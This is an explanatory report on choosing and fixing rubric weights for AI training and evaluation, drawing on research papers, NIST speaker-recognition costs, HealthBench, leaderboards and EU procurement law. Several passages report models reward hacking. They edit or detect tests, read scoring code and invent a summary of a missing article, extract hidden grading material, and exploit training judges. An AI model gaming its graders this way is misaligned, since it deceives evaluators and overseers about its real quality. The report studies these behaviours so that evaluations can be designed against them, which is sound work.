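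Correcting the scores by rescaling them until every gain is equal can make a judge's rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried this with correct labels for every criterion, the share of answer sets that one judge ranked perfectly fell from 75 to 70 per cent. Rescaling enlarges errors along with the signal, and in the example it would multiply the judge's errors on the vague criterion by five.

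Clipping, which limits how far apart two answers can be on any one criterion, worked better. Training with clipped scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 43.3 to 52.2 on a writing benchmark, while training with unclipped scores raised it to 45.8. Clipping stops one overconfident score from outweighing several others, but an answer can still make up for failing a hard criterion by meeting many easy ones. Writing is also the subject in which the ordinary weighted sum did no harm in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so the result is weak evidence that clipping would help in medicine.

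Fan and colleagues also warn against using official importance weights directly. Compared with equal weights, these weights made perfect rankings rarer in four of ten tests, more common in four, and equally common in two. But the "true" ranking in these tests is based on the number of criteria each answer satisfies, which already treats all criteria as equal, so unequal weights should be expected to produce different rankings.

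An evaluator who fixes the weights early should also fix the judge, including its version and instructions, because changing the judge can change the effective weights even if the stated weights stay the same.

### Small models and model judges

Most of the models in these experiments have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 points. Much stronger models might behave differently. They would find the critical decisions easier and so have less incentive to avoid them, but they might also be better at finding what a judge will accept.

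Language models also did nearly all the judging. The main judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the gap was wider on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Appropriateness fell in all three judges' scores, but the size of the drop varied widely. It was 28 points with the main judge, 19 with a judge from another company, and 8 with one from the same family as the training judge.

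The judges did not always agree on which answers were better overall. When two of them compared science answers without a rubric, one chose the trained model in almost every pair on which it reached a clear decision, and the other chose the untrained model in about 90 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete and more repetitive, and the judges weighted completeness and brevity differently. Deciding whether training has made answers worse can therefore require choosing weights.

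Researchers have run this kind of test in only four subjects, and the science rubrics also differed from the rest in length and style. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. All the medical tests scored a single reply, although a doctor would often ask a question first.

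## Whether to revise a rubric while a model is being trained

The training runs described so far all kept their rubrics fixed, which several research groups think is a mistake. They raise the strongest objection to fixing a rubric early, which is that a rubric written before training describes the faults of the models that exist then, and a model in training soon has different ones.

Part of the objection is that a criterion can become saturated, meaning that every answer the model writes to a question earns full marks on it, so it no longer affects training. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained a small model to write video scripts and checked for saturation each time a request came up. They replaced saturated criteria in about 3,300 of 10,700 checks.

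A fixed rubric can also miss faults that appear only during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper about an AI technique. The rubric's only criterion was to mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained Python code, a fault that few people would think to forbid in advance. In a second run, the rubric could change and gained a criterion against irrelevant code, after which code became rarer in the answers.

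### How evolving rubrics work

DR Tulu is a model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and writes reports. Shao and colleagues trained it with an evolving rubric for each question.

1. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes initial criteria from what it finds. These stay in force throughout.
2. At each training step, DR Tulu writes several answers to the question.
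3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers and the existing criteria, then proposes up to five new ones. Some reward strengths that the rubric has missed, and others penalise faults, such as copying sources word for word.
4. A judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria, and the training algorithm adjusts the model.
5. The software deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the widest spread of scores.

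This procedure revises the criteria, and GPT-4.1 returns a title and a description for each new one but no weight. Adding criteria still changes the balance. If a rubric grows from five equally weighted criteria to ten, each original criterion's share of the total weight falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), also adds criteria during training. It finds them by comparing answers from the current model with answers from a reference model.

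Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, revise both criteria and weights. At each step, one language model writes several answers and also several complete rubrics, each with its own weights. A judge scores every answer under every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score. The rubrics earn rewards too, in four equal parts:

- the spread of the scores that the rubric produces;
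- the variety of its criteria;
- its similarity to a reference rubric written in advance;
- how much the answers improve on the reference rubric when the model revises them using the new one.

The first part is the standard deviation of the rubric's scores. It is 0 if the rubric gives four answers 0.8 each, and 0.22 if it gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Tian and colleagues change much less. Their method, RARE, replaces up to three saturated criteria at a time and leaves the others alone. Each replacement has the same maximum score as the old criterion, so the relative weights never change. In one case, eight scripts all contained the elements the user had requested, so RARE replaced the criterion for including them with one for whether the plot made causal sense. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another got none because its ghost turned out to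 be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained. An evaluator who had promised only to keep the weights fixed could make this change without breaking the promise.

### Results against fixed rubrics

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a different method from EvoRubrics, keeps a fixed base rubric and adds a pool of up to ten evolving criteria, which the model being trained also learns to write. The table compares three studies that each tested a fixed rubric, their own changing rubric and a rival one. Each study used its own tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

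| Study | Parameters (billions) | Fixed rubric | The study's own changing rubric | Rival changing rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 4 | 27.75 | 36.64 | 8.04 |
| Ding and colleagues | 8 | 38.33 | 42.27 | 37.74 |
| Guan and colleagues | 8 | 52.90 | 56.28 | 53.19 |
| Guan and colleagues | 14 | 59.05 | 61.13 | 59.07 |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 | 71.98 | 75.80 | 70.37 |

Each group's own method beat the fixed rubric by 2 to 9 points, but the competing methods they tested either beat it by less than a third of a point or did worse. Ding and colleagues compared theirs with OnlineRubrics, which had beaten fixed rubrics by up to 8 per cent in its own paper. Tian and colleagues compared theirs with an adaptation of DR Tulu's method. In DR Tulu's own tests, removing the evolving criteria had lowered scores by up to 2 points.

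Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, which may explain much of this pattern. Ding and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. Their smaller OnlineRubrics model scored 8.04, below the untrained model's 22.48, so it looks like the run failed and wasn't a fair test.

Guan and colleagues' comparison is more informative because the alternative they tested differs mainly in who writes the criteria. When a separate model wrote new criteria but never learned to write better ones, the gain over a fixed rubric was 0.29 points for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger, so changing the rubric did very little by itself.

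An evaluator can get some of the benefit of revision before training by writing criteria after a web search and aiming them at observed flaws, then keeping the rubric unchanged. Shao and colleagues found that fixed rubrics written after a web search led to an average score of 56.7, against 55.6 for those written from a language model's memory. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, replacement criteria aimed at observed flaws gained 3.8 points over the fixed rubric, while those aimed at desired qualities gained 2.0. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics that mostly list things to include leave errors unpunished.

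### One checkpoint, two rubrics

Tian and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, using a version of RARE in which all requests for one type of video share a rubric. For each of three video types, they saved the model just before the first revision took effect, after 16 to 22 training steps. They then continued training two copies of it on the same data in the same order, one with the original rubric and one with the revised rubric.

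The branches were compared on twelve fixed measures of script quality. The branch with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points out of 100 after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty. Since the branches differed only in their rubrics, this is the cleanest evidence that revision can help, though it comes from three pairs of runs and the gap was less than a point.

The comparison doesn't show that a rubric should keep changing, because neither rubric changed during the twenty steps. The original was hardly out of date, since GPT-5.4 had written it from the untrained model's scripts. The revised rubric may have done better because it reflected the model's progress, or because it was an improved second draft. Before committing to a rubric, an evaluator could get a second draft by trying the first on existing models and correcting it.

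### A diagnosis that goes out of date

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, studied how to improve an agent without training its model. They instead revised the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control rules that turn a model into an agent. In each round, the system compares failed runs with a rubric, picks the ten most useful criteria and proposes changes to the harness. The rubric guides these proposals, but the system adopts a change only if performance on separate validation tasks improves enough.

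| Version | Average score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 44.2 |
| Harness revised with the initial rubric throughout | 44.4 |
| Harness revised without a rubric | 45.8 |
| Harness revised with an evolving rubric | 53.7 |

Many rounds of revision with the initial rubric achieved almost nothing on new tasks. Chen and colleagues traced the reason in one subject, office-style knowledge work. They measured coverage, the share of failed runs that break at least one of the prioritised criteria. Coverage fell over the rounds under the static rubric and stayed high in most rounds under the evolving one. An early criterion in the evolving rubric checked whether the agent ran the scripts it had written, and later criteria checked whether the output file existed and had the right name. A static rubric keeps directing repairs at problems the agent has already overcome.

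The static rubric did better than no rubric in information retrieval, software engineering and mathematics. It did worse in knowledge work (34.0 against 44.0) and coding (57.0 against 65.1), a difference of about five tasks out of 50 and seven out of 86, respectively. The evidence that an outdated rubric is worse than none is therefore weaker than the evidence that an updated one is better.

### Leaving out criteria at random

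*Rubric Dropout* offers a way to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each training step, the method ignores a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria but always keeps at least three. It scores all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison is fair. The wording and weights stay the same, and the final evaluation uses every criterion.

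To measure exploitation, the researchers tested the model every 20 steps on questions and criteria outside the training data. Two judges scored the same answers: GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training rewards, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers look at how the gap between the scores (GPT-4o-mini's minus Claude's) changes rather than at its size, because a constant bias in one judge would shift that judge's whole curve but could not make one curve fall while the other rises.

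With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. The table compares this run and a science run with runs that dropped half the criteria. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

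| Subject | Criteria used in training | Best score from the stronger judge | Later score from the stronger judge | Later gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine | Half at a time | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | All | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | Half at a time | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout barely changed the best score in medicine and raised it by about 2 points in science. It mainly slowed the later decline, and the science model still lost 16 points from its peak. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the same benefit, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much to run. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria made the medical model slightly worse than using them all. Most settings had only one training run.

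These gains look odd beside the earlier result that random weights act like their average when the total is linear. *Rubric Dropout* confirms that result for the first stage of the calculation. Let f be the chance of dropping a criterion, w₁ the weight of criterion 1, and d₁ the answer's score on it minus the average for the group. The answer's lead under the full rubric is u = w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ. If each criterion drops out independently, then

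average lead with dropout = (1 − f) × u

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + … + wₘ²dₘ²)

Dropout shrinks every answer's average lead in the same proportion, which by itself would change nothing, but it adds more noise to leads that come from fewer criteria. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, and f is 0.5. If the first answer's lead comes from a single criterion, it is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the second answer's lead comes from four criteria worth a point each, the average is also 2, but the standard deviation is only 1. The researchers suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, though they call this intuition rather than an established mechanism.

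The next stage of the calculation isn't linear, which may matter as much. The algorithm divides each lead by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose answer A alone meets a criterion worth 4, and answer B alone meets three criteria worth 1 each. Under the full rubric A wins by 4 to 3, and with only two answers the division turns any win into an advantage of 1. If each criterion independently drops out half the time, A wins in 50 per cent of draws, B wins in 44 per cent, and they tie in the rest, so A's average advantage falls from 1 to 0.06. Using the average weights instead would halve A's lead, but its advantage after the division would still be 1.

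Unlike dropout, POW3R reweights the criteria according to the model's latest answers, giving more weight to criteria that currently separate them. When the researchers tried it, the medical model's later score was 27.0, below the 28.2 from fixed weights. They suspect that POW3R increased the pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

### Lost comparisons and new discretion

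The main argument against revision is that scores cannot be compared over time if the rubric changes. When Tian and colleagues replaced saturated criteria with ones aimed at flaws, the average score fell from 1.00 on the old criteria to 0.82 on the new ones, although the scripts were the same. A change in score may therefore reflect a harder or easier rubric rather than a change in the model. To tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's, evaluators have to score both with the same criteria and weights.

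Revision also reintroduces post hoc weighting, because the reviser sees the answers before deciding what counts. An evaluator who revised the rubric for a public ranking this way could add any criterion that a disfavoured model failed. An automated reviser may have no preferred model, but its objective still affects which criteria it chooses. DR Tulu's procedure and EvoRubrics both favour criteria that spread the scores out, and a criterion can do that by measuring something unrelated to quality, such as heading style.

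EvoRubrics, the method with the most freedom to revise weights, still depended on a rubric written in advance. Ding and colleagues tested a version without this reference rubric, in which the rubric writer learned only from its own criteria. On a medical test that neither version had trained on, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.0 before training, 60.5 after training with the reference rubric, and 41.7 after training without it. Ding and colleagues think that the rubrics drifted towards safety topics common in the training data.

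Retiring a saturated criterion has its own risk, because the model may stop meeting it. Tian and colleagues checked new scripts against the retired criteria, on which every script had earned full marks when the criteria were replaced. Halfway through training, 87 per cent of new scripts still earned full marks on all the retired criteria, and 90 per cent did at the end. Some scripts might have slipped even if the criteria had been kept, but a requirement that a model has met once still needs checking. A saturated criterion is useless for ranking models or training them further, yet a hospital choosing a model would want to know that every candidate recognises an emergency.

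### Separating the training rubric from the final evaluation

Several of these studies let the training rubric change but compare the finished models on fixed criteria. The saturation objection then applies mainly to the developer's training rubric, and the need for comparable scores applies to the evaluator's fixed one. Shao and colleagues found that the training runs with the highest rewards did not always produce the best final scores, which is a practical reason to keep the two rubrics separate.

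| Study | Final criteria | Final judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Four public benchmarks | Different from the training judge |
| Guan and colleagues | Five public benchmarks | From a different company than the training judge |
| Ding and colleagues | Four public benchmarks | Same as the training judge |
| Tian and colleagues | Twelve equally weighted measures | Same model that revised the training rubrics |

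Fixed criteria give limited protection if the judge is not independent. Ding and colleagues' final test uses the same judge as training, so a model that has learned to persuade that judge can do so again. In Tian and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.4 scored scripts from models trained on criteria that GPT-5.4 had written. Tian and colleagues partly addressed this by asking five doctoral students to compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model had written each one. The majority preferred the script from the model trained with the evolving rubric in 38 pairs and the script from the model trained with the fixed rubric in 13.

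Chen and colleagues separate the tasks as well. They use one set to find failures and a second to decide which changes to adopt, and they leave a third untouched until the end. An evaluator could separate criteria in the same way, letting developers revise their training rubrics freely while keeping some final criteria outside their control. If the final rubric proved defective, the evaluator could change it between rounds, under amendment rules registered in advance, and rescore the older models.

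None of these studies tests whether fixing the weights before training makes an evaluation more trustworthy. The public benchmarks come closest. HealthBench, for example, had published its criteria and weights before Ding and colleagues and Guan and colleagues trained their models. But both groups trained on HealthBench questions, so their models could have been tuned to the test, and neither group compared the published weights with weights chosen later. A direct test would have one group of evaluators seal their weights before training and another choose weights after seeing the scores on each criterion. Independent experts could then judge which group's ranking of the models better matched their quality.

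## What has happened in AI evaluations with visible or changed scoring

Until somebody runs such a test, the closest evidence comes from real evaluations in which developers could see the scoring rules or organisers changed them. Because several things usually changed at once, these cases are better evidence of how developers and models respond to a scoring rule than of how much difference the rule made.

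### Published error costs in speaker recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its current series of speaker recognition evaluations in 1996. A system receives one recording of a target speaker and a second recording, and must decide whether the target is speaking in the second. It can miss the target, or it can raise a false alarm about somebody else. NIST weights the two errors and publishes the weights in an evaluation plan. The plan from NIST (2010) defines the total as

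cost = C₁ × M × p + C₂ × F × (1 − p)

M is the share of target recordings that the system misses, and F is the share of other recordings that it wrongly accepts. NIST chooses the penalty for a miss (C₁), the penalty for a false alarm (C₂), and the assumed probability that the target is speaking (p).

Until 2008 these were 10, 1 and 0.01, and NIST's slides on the earlier metric give the same figures. In 2010 NIST changed them to 1, 1 and 0.001 for the core test and one optional test. It also divides the total by the cost of a system that always answers no, which reduces the two versions to

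old cost = M + 9.9 × F

new cost = M + 999 × F

Relative to a miss, a false alarm therefore counted about a hundred times as much as before. The table applies both formulas to two invented systems, where a lower cost is better.

| | Misses (per cent) | False alarms (per cent) | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.600 |
| System B | 30 | 0.01 | 0.301 | 0.400 |

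The reason for the change was that false alarms create work for the people using the system. If an agency searches 1,000 phone calls for a person who made one of them, a system with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent flags about ten wrong calls, which somebody then has to listen to. *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* (Doddington, 2012) describes very low false alarm rates as the region of interest for intelligence work.

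Entrants knew the new weighting while they were building their systems. ABC (2010), a joint team from South Africa, the Czech Republic and Canada, reported making all its development decisions to suit it. Part of the adjustment was trivial, because a team can raise its threshold for accepting a match without getting better at recognising voices. Under the old weighting, the best policy was to accept a match when the evidence favoured it by about 10 to 1, and under the new weighting by about 1,000 to 1.

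At the new threshold, a system made so few false alarms on the 2008 test data that ABC could not measure their rate reliably. A rule of thumb in the field is that a reliable estimate needs at least 30 errors, so the team assembled about 2.6 million non-matching pairs of telephone recordings. It also found that the database sometimes listed one person under two identities. If a system correctly matched recordings from the two identities, the match was scored as a false alarm, which now counted 1,000 times as much as a miss. These labelling errors had mattered little under the old weights but could now distort development. Removing the suspect pairs greatly changed the error curves for male speakers.

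Other entrants had the same measurement problem. At their request, NIST offered an extended core test of about 6.5 million trials alongside the standard one of 570,000 (Martin and Greenberg, 2010, *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)*).

Many systems produced fewer false alarms in 2010. *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011) suggests that the new scoring weights may have helped focus research on low false-alarm rates. The caution is warranted because higher thresholds would have reduced false alarms anyway.

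*Towards Reduced False-Alarms Using Cohorts* (Karam, Campbell and Dehak, 2011) describes several methods designed specifically for the new costs. One of them cut the cost on development data by 12 per cent, but its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common) rose from 1.3 to 4.8 per cent. Another cut the cost by 25 per cent with a smaller sacrifice elsewhere. On the actual 2010 test, that second method cut the cost by only 5 per cent, or by 10 per cent after the researchers added better-matched comparison recordings.

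The multitask models predict this pattern, in which effort goes to whatever is weighted heavily and performance suffers elsewhere. It isn't optimisation against the grader if users really do want few false alarms. But someone who minded both kinds of error equally would have been worse off with the first method, and the gains that didn't carry over were of little use to anyone.

Alvin Martin, who had coordinated the series for NIST since 1996, recalled in a 2012 talk that the change upset many participants, although he judged the outcome fairly satisfactory. It also interrupted his chart of progress over the years, because costs went up in 2010 and were not comparable with earlier ones. To allow some comparison, NIST also computed the old cost and encouraged teams to run their old systems on new data, as ABC did with its 2008 system.

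For 2012, NIST planned to average two costs, one with p at 0.001 and the other with p at 0.01. The researcher Niko Brümmer had pointed out that a team scored at a single setting needs only one good threshold, so its probability estimates can be wrong everywhere else. Scoring at two settings requires good estimates at two thresholds. The average therefore tests more than a single cost with an intermediate weighting would, because the system makes a different set of decisions under each cost.

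### Models that can see how they are scored

A language model working as an agent can sometimes read the scoring code during a task, whereas speaker recognition teams had to read a plan and rebuild their systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function as on tasks where it generally could not. METR did not attribute the whole difference to visibility, because the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, including difficulty.

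Asking models not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for several versions of one prompt. The model hacked in 80 per cent of attempts with the original wording, in 80 per cent when told not to cheat, and in 95 per cent when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended.

To separate visibility from difficulty, researchers have to keep the task the same and change what the model can see. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, comes close to this, using programming tasks altered so that a model can pass the tests only by cheating. When the models could read and edit the tests, they often cheated. When the tests were hidden, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, unaltered tasks, presumably because models use the tests to work out what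 a program should do. Making the tests readable but not editable restored performance on the original tasks and prevented some of the cheating, because models could no longer rewrite the tests. Some models still cheated by writing code that recognised the test cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also held the task constant, but varied how easily models could cheat. It had five models play the word game Wordle on a computer that contained a file with the solution. The experiment used six levels of concealment, from a file in plain view to an encrypted one deep in a maze of folders, and ran each model 30 times at each level. Cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Two of the models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. Ease of access therefore affects cheating even when the honest task is equally hard. However, the file contained the solution,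 which helps a model cheat more than a list of weights would.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a model had to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files was empty. The model could see that the scoring code checked only for an answer in the right format. In the printed example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that code and invented a summary of the missing article. Every model tested exploited the scoring in most of the settings. The study did not repeat the tests with the scoring rule hidden, so it can't show how much visibility contributed. In four pairs of models, the version with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited the scoring 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version without it.

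These experiments support the narrow conclusion that models exploit a grader more when they can access it easily. None of them compares a rubric with visible weights to the same rubric with sealed weights.

A capable model may also try to find scoring information that is hidden from it. Rogero describes several cases from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks, sometimes using elaborate methods to extract the grading material from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR's August 2026 investigation of agents in an OpenAI evaluation found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how it was scored. An evaluator therefore has to keep sealed weights off any machine or network that the models can reach, in addition to not publishing them.

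A leak also makes comparisons between models unfair. NIST pointed out in late 2025 that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the evaluator's intent. It cited tests by the company Scale AI in which models with web search looked up benchmark answers. Blocking the site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15 per cent.

### HealthBench and the value of a long answer

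OpenAI published HealthBench, with its criteria and weights, in May 2025, before it released any of the models compared below. Physicians had given each criterion between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication and completeness among the qualities the rubrics assess, but does not list brevity separately.

Long answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and scores rose with length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, acknowledges that developers can use length to raise scores without making answers safer or more useful. From then on the company reported scores adjusted for length, using a method it had set out for HealthBench Professional, a related test for clinicians. It ran several of its own models at different levels of wordiness, measured how the score changed with length, and fitted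 a straight line. For HealthBench the result is

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (L − 2,000) ÷ 500

where L is the average length of the answers in characters.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

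GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last, which reverses the order of four of the ten pairs of models. But in four of the re-scoring studies, no alternative weighting reversed more than one pair.

The figures show that a rubric written by experts and fixed in advance can still rank the wordiest model first. They are also consistent with the experiments in which models trained on similar rubrics wrote far longer answers. But they don't show that OpenAI tuned GPT-5.1 to HealthBench, since a company might make a chatbot's answers longer for many reasons.

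The penalty is 3.92 points per 500 characters on a harder subset of HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that several physicians agreed on. Such criteria may be harder to satisfy by adding text. Alternatively, the penalty may be small because all five models score above 94 on that test, which leaves little room for longer answers to gain points.

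### When a late change is a repair

The length adjustment counts as post hoc weighting because OpenAI made it after scoring the older models, when it knew which ones were wordy and had a new model to launch. Without the adjustment, however, OpenAI would have kept publishing a ranking that it knew rewarded padding.

Several features make the change easier to defend. The fault can be explained without mentioning which model won. OpenAI estimated the penalty by varying the length of answers, a method that doesn't depend on the ranking, and applied the penalty to every model. It also published the raw scores and lengths, so readers can undo the adjustment or try another. The neutral length of 2,000 characters can't affect the ranking, even though it looks arbitrary, because changing it moves every score by the same amount.

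The published figures also help check whether OpenAI chose the length penalty to favour GPT-5.5, the model it was launching. GPT-5.5 would have come first with a penalty of about 4 points per 500 characters, but OpenAI used 2.99, which leaves it third. That penalty still helped GPT-5.5 against GPT-5, cutting its deficit from 4.7 points to 1.2. Its lead over GPT-5.4, the comparison that the system card emphasises, went from 2.7 to 2.5. GPT-5.1 loses first place with any penalty above about 0.4, so that result hardly depends on the exact number, but it comes last only if the penalty exceeds about 2.2.

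The length penalty also faces technical objections. Longer answers sometimes contain details the patient needs, and the penalty cancels credit for those as well as for padding. The slope comes only from OpenAI's models and may not suit other companies'. Short answers receive a bonus, so an empty one would gain about 12 points if the formula were applied literally. The penalty is also now a published weight, so a developer can raise the adjusted score by cutting 500 characters whenever the cut loses fewer than 2.99 rubric points, whether or not it helps anyone.

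The same system card contains a more doubtful kind of correction. On a set of difficult prompts about hate speech, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated the drop and attributed it to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. That explanation may well be right, and OpenAI left the original score in the table with a note. But the card describes no similar search for mistakes behind the high scores. Checking only disappointing results biases the corrections towards a favoured model, even if each correction is sound.

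NIST's change of costs in 2010 avoids most of these difficulties because entrants learned of it before they submitted results. Nobody could have made the change to favour a system after seeing its results, and the old cost remained available for comparison. An evaluator that discovers a fault after results are submitted can still publish the original and repaired scores side by side until the next round. If the fault is dangerous, as when a rubric rewards unsafe medical advice, waiting is harder to justify, and the original ranking should at least carry a warning.

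### Composite indexes and private entries

Composite indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one score, change more often than single benchmarks because their component benchmarks stop being useful. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) describes it as a selection of benchmarks with prescribed weights for categories of ability. The index has numbered versions, and the paper treats version 3.0, which has ten benchmarks, as a historical list. Version numbers help readers avoid comparing scores from different formulas, but they don't prevent post hoc weighting, because the people who draw up a new version have seen how current models perform on the candidate benchmarks.

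Adding a benchmark that resembles another already on the list causes double counting, even when the formula stays the same. Lin and Lin propose a rule to prevent this, in which

weight of a benchmark = 1 ÷ (sum of its similarities to every benchmark on the list, including itself)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from comparing written descriptions of the benchmarks. A benchmark unlike all the others has a weight of 1. If somebody adds an exact copy, each of the two gets a weight of 0.5, and together they count as much as the original did. (The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1.)

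Lin and Lin tested the rule on 148 benchmarks by adding copies of existing ones and recalculating the ranking of 354 model set-ups. A set-up moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with the new rule. Because the weights depend on descriptions of the benchmarks and not on scores, the organisers of an index could announce the rule years ahead and let it set the weights of benchmarks that don't exist yet. They would still have discretion over which benchmarks to admit and how to describe them. The rule made rankings steadier but not more accurate, since it predicted results on unseen benchmarks about as well as equal weights did.

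Missing scores can also change the weights. Lin and Lin collected developers' self-reported scores and found them for only about 10 per cent of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. A benchmark that a developer leaves out has no weight for that developer's model. If the rule halves the weights of two near-identical benchmarks and a developer reports only one of them, the ability they measure counts for half as much as intended. Lin and Lin's remedy is to calculate the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks reported for it. This handles duplicates but can't recover a poor score that the developer didn't publish.

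Selective reporting can distort a ranking that has no rubric weights. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. It found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The large companies also received more of the Arena's data on what users ask and prefer, which helped them tune their models to its voters.

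Testing several versions privately and publishing only the best result raises a developer's score even if the versions are equally good. If 27 versions have the same true rating and their measured ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest measured rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor who enters once gets no such advantage. Fixing the rubric's weights in advance would not prevent this, because the developer chooses among results without changing the weights. The organiser would also have to limit the number of entries in advance or publish every entry's score.

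## Public contracts and hospital ratings that set weights in advance

AI evaluators mostly decide for themselves when to fix weights and whether to publish them, but European Union law requires public buyers to announce their weights before anybody bids. Otherwise, an official who had seen the bids could choose weights that favour a friend's company. A 1992 directive already contained much the same rule, so courts have had time to work out which parts of a scoring method it covers.

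### What a public buyer must fix, and when

Article 67(5) of Directive 2014/24/EU, the EU's main law on public contracts, requires a buyer to state in the tender documents the relative weight of each award criterion, unless price alone decides the contract. The buyer may give a range instead of an exact weight, provided the range isn't too wide. If weighting is impossible for objective reasons, the buyer must list the criteria in decreasing order of importance.

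The last two exceptions can let a buyer pick the winner after seeing the scores. In the earlier example with accuracy, safety and brevity, model A wins with weights of 0.6/0.3/0.1 and model B wins with 0.5/0.4/0.1. Both weightings put the criteria in the same order, so a buyer who had announced only the order could still choose either model. So could a buyer who had announced a range of 0.5 to 0.6 for accuracy.

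Even exact weights may not determine which bid wins, as the European Court of Justice case *TNS Dimarso* (2016) shows. In January 2012 the Flemish Region of Belgium invited bids for a large housing survey, with 50 points out of 100 for quality and 50 for price. Its committee first rated the quality of each bid as high, satisfactory or low, a scale it had not announced, and then considered price. Three of the four bids were rated high, and Ipsos won with the cheapest of the three. TNS Dimarso, whose bid was also rated high, asked the Belgian courts to annul the award.

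A 50/50 weighting doesn't specify how to convert prices into points. The Belgian court mentioned several methods. One gives points in inverse proportion to price, so a bid twice as expensive as the cheapest gets half the points. Another gives the cheapest bid full points and the most expensive none, and scores the others linearly in between. The table applies both methods to the real prices for the basic survey, assuming 40 points for high quality and 20 for low quality.

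| Bidder | Price (euros) | Quality | Total, proportional method | Total, straight-line method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 913,570 | High | 86.1 | 65.5 |
| GfK | 975,520 | High | 83.2 | 44.1 |
| TNS Dimarso | 987,360 | High | 82.7 | 40.0 |
| New Information & Data | 842,608 | Low | 70.0 | 70.0 |

With the same weights, Ipsos wins under the first method and the low-quality bid wins under the second. The quality scale also affects the result. Under the proportional method, Dimarso could have overtaken Ipsos with a quality lead of 3.5 points out of 50, but the scale has only three levels and cannot record so small a lead.

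The Court of Justice held that buyers need not publish the method that turns bids into scores, because an evaluation committee needs some leeway to organise its work. But the method may not change the criteria or their relative weights, and to avoid favouritism, the buyer must normally settle it before opening the bids. The judgment interprets a 2004 directive whose rule on weights is almost the same as the one in the 2014 directive.

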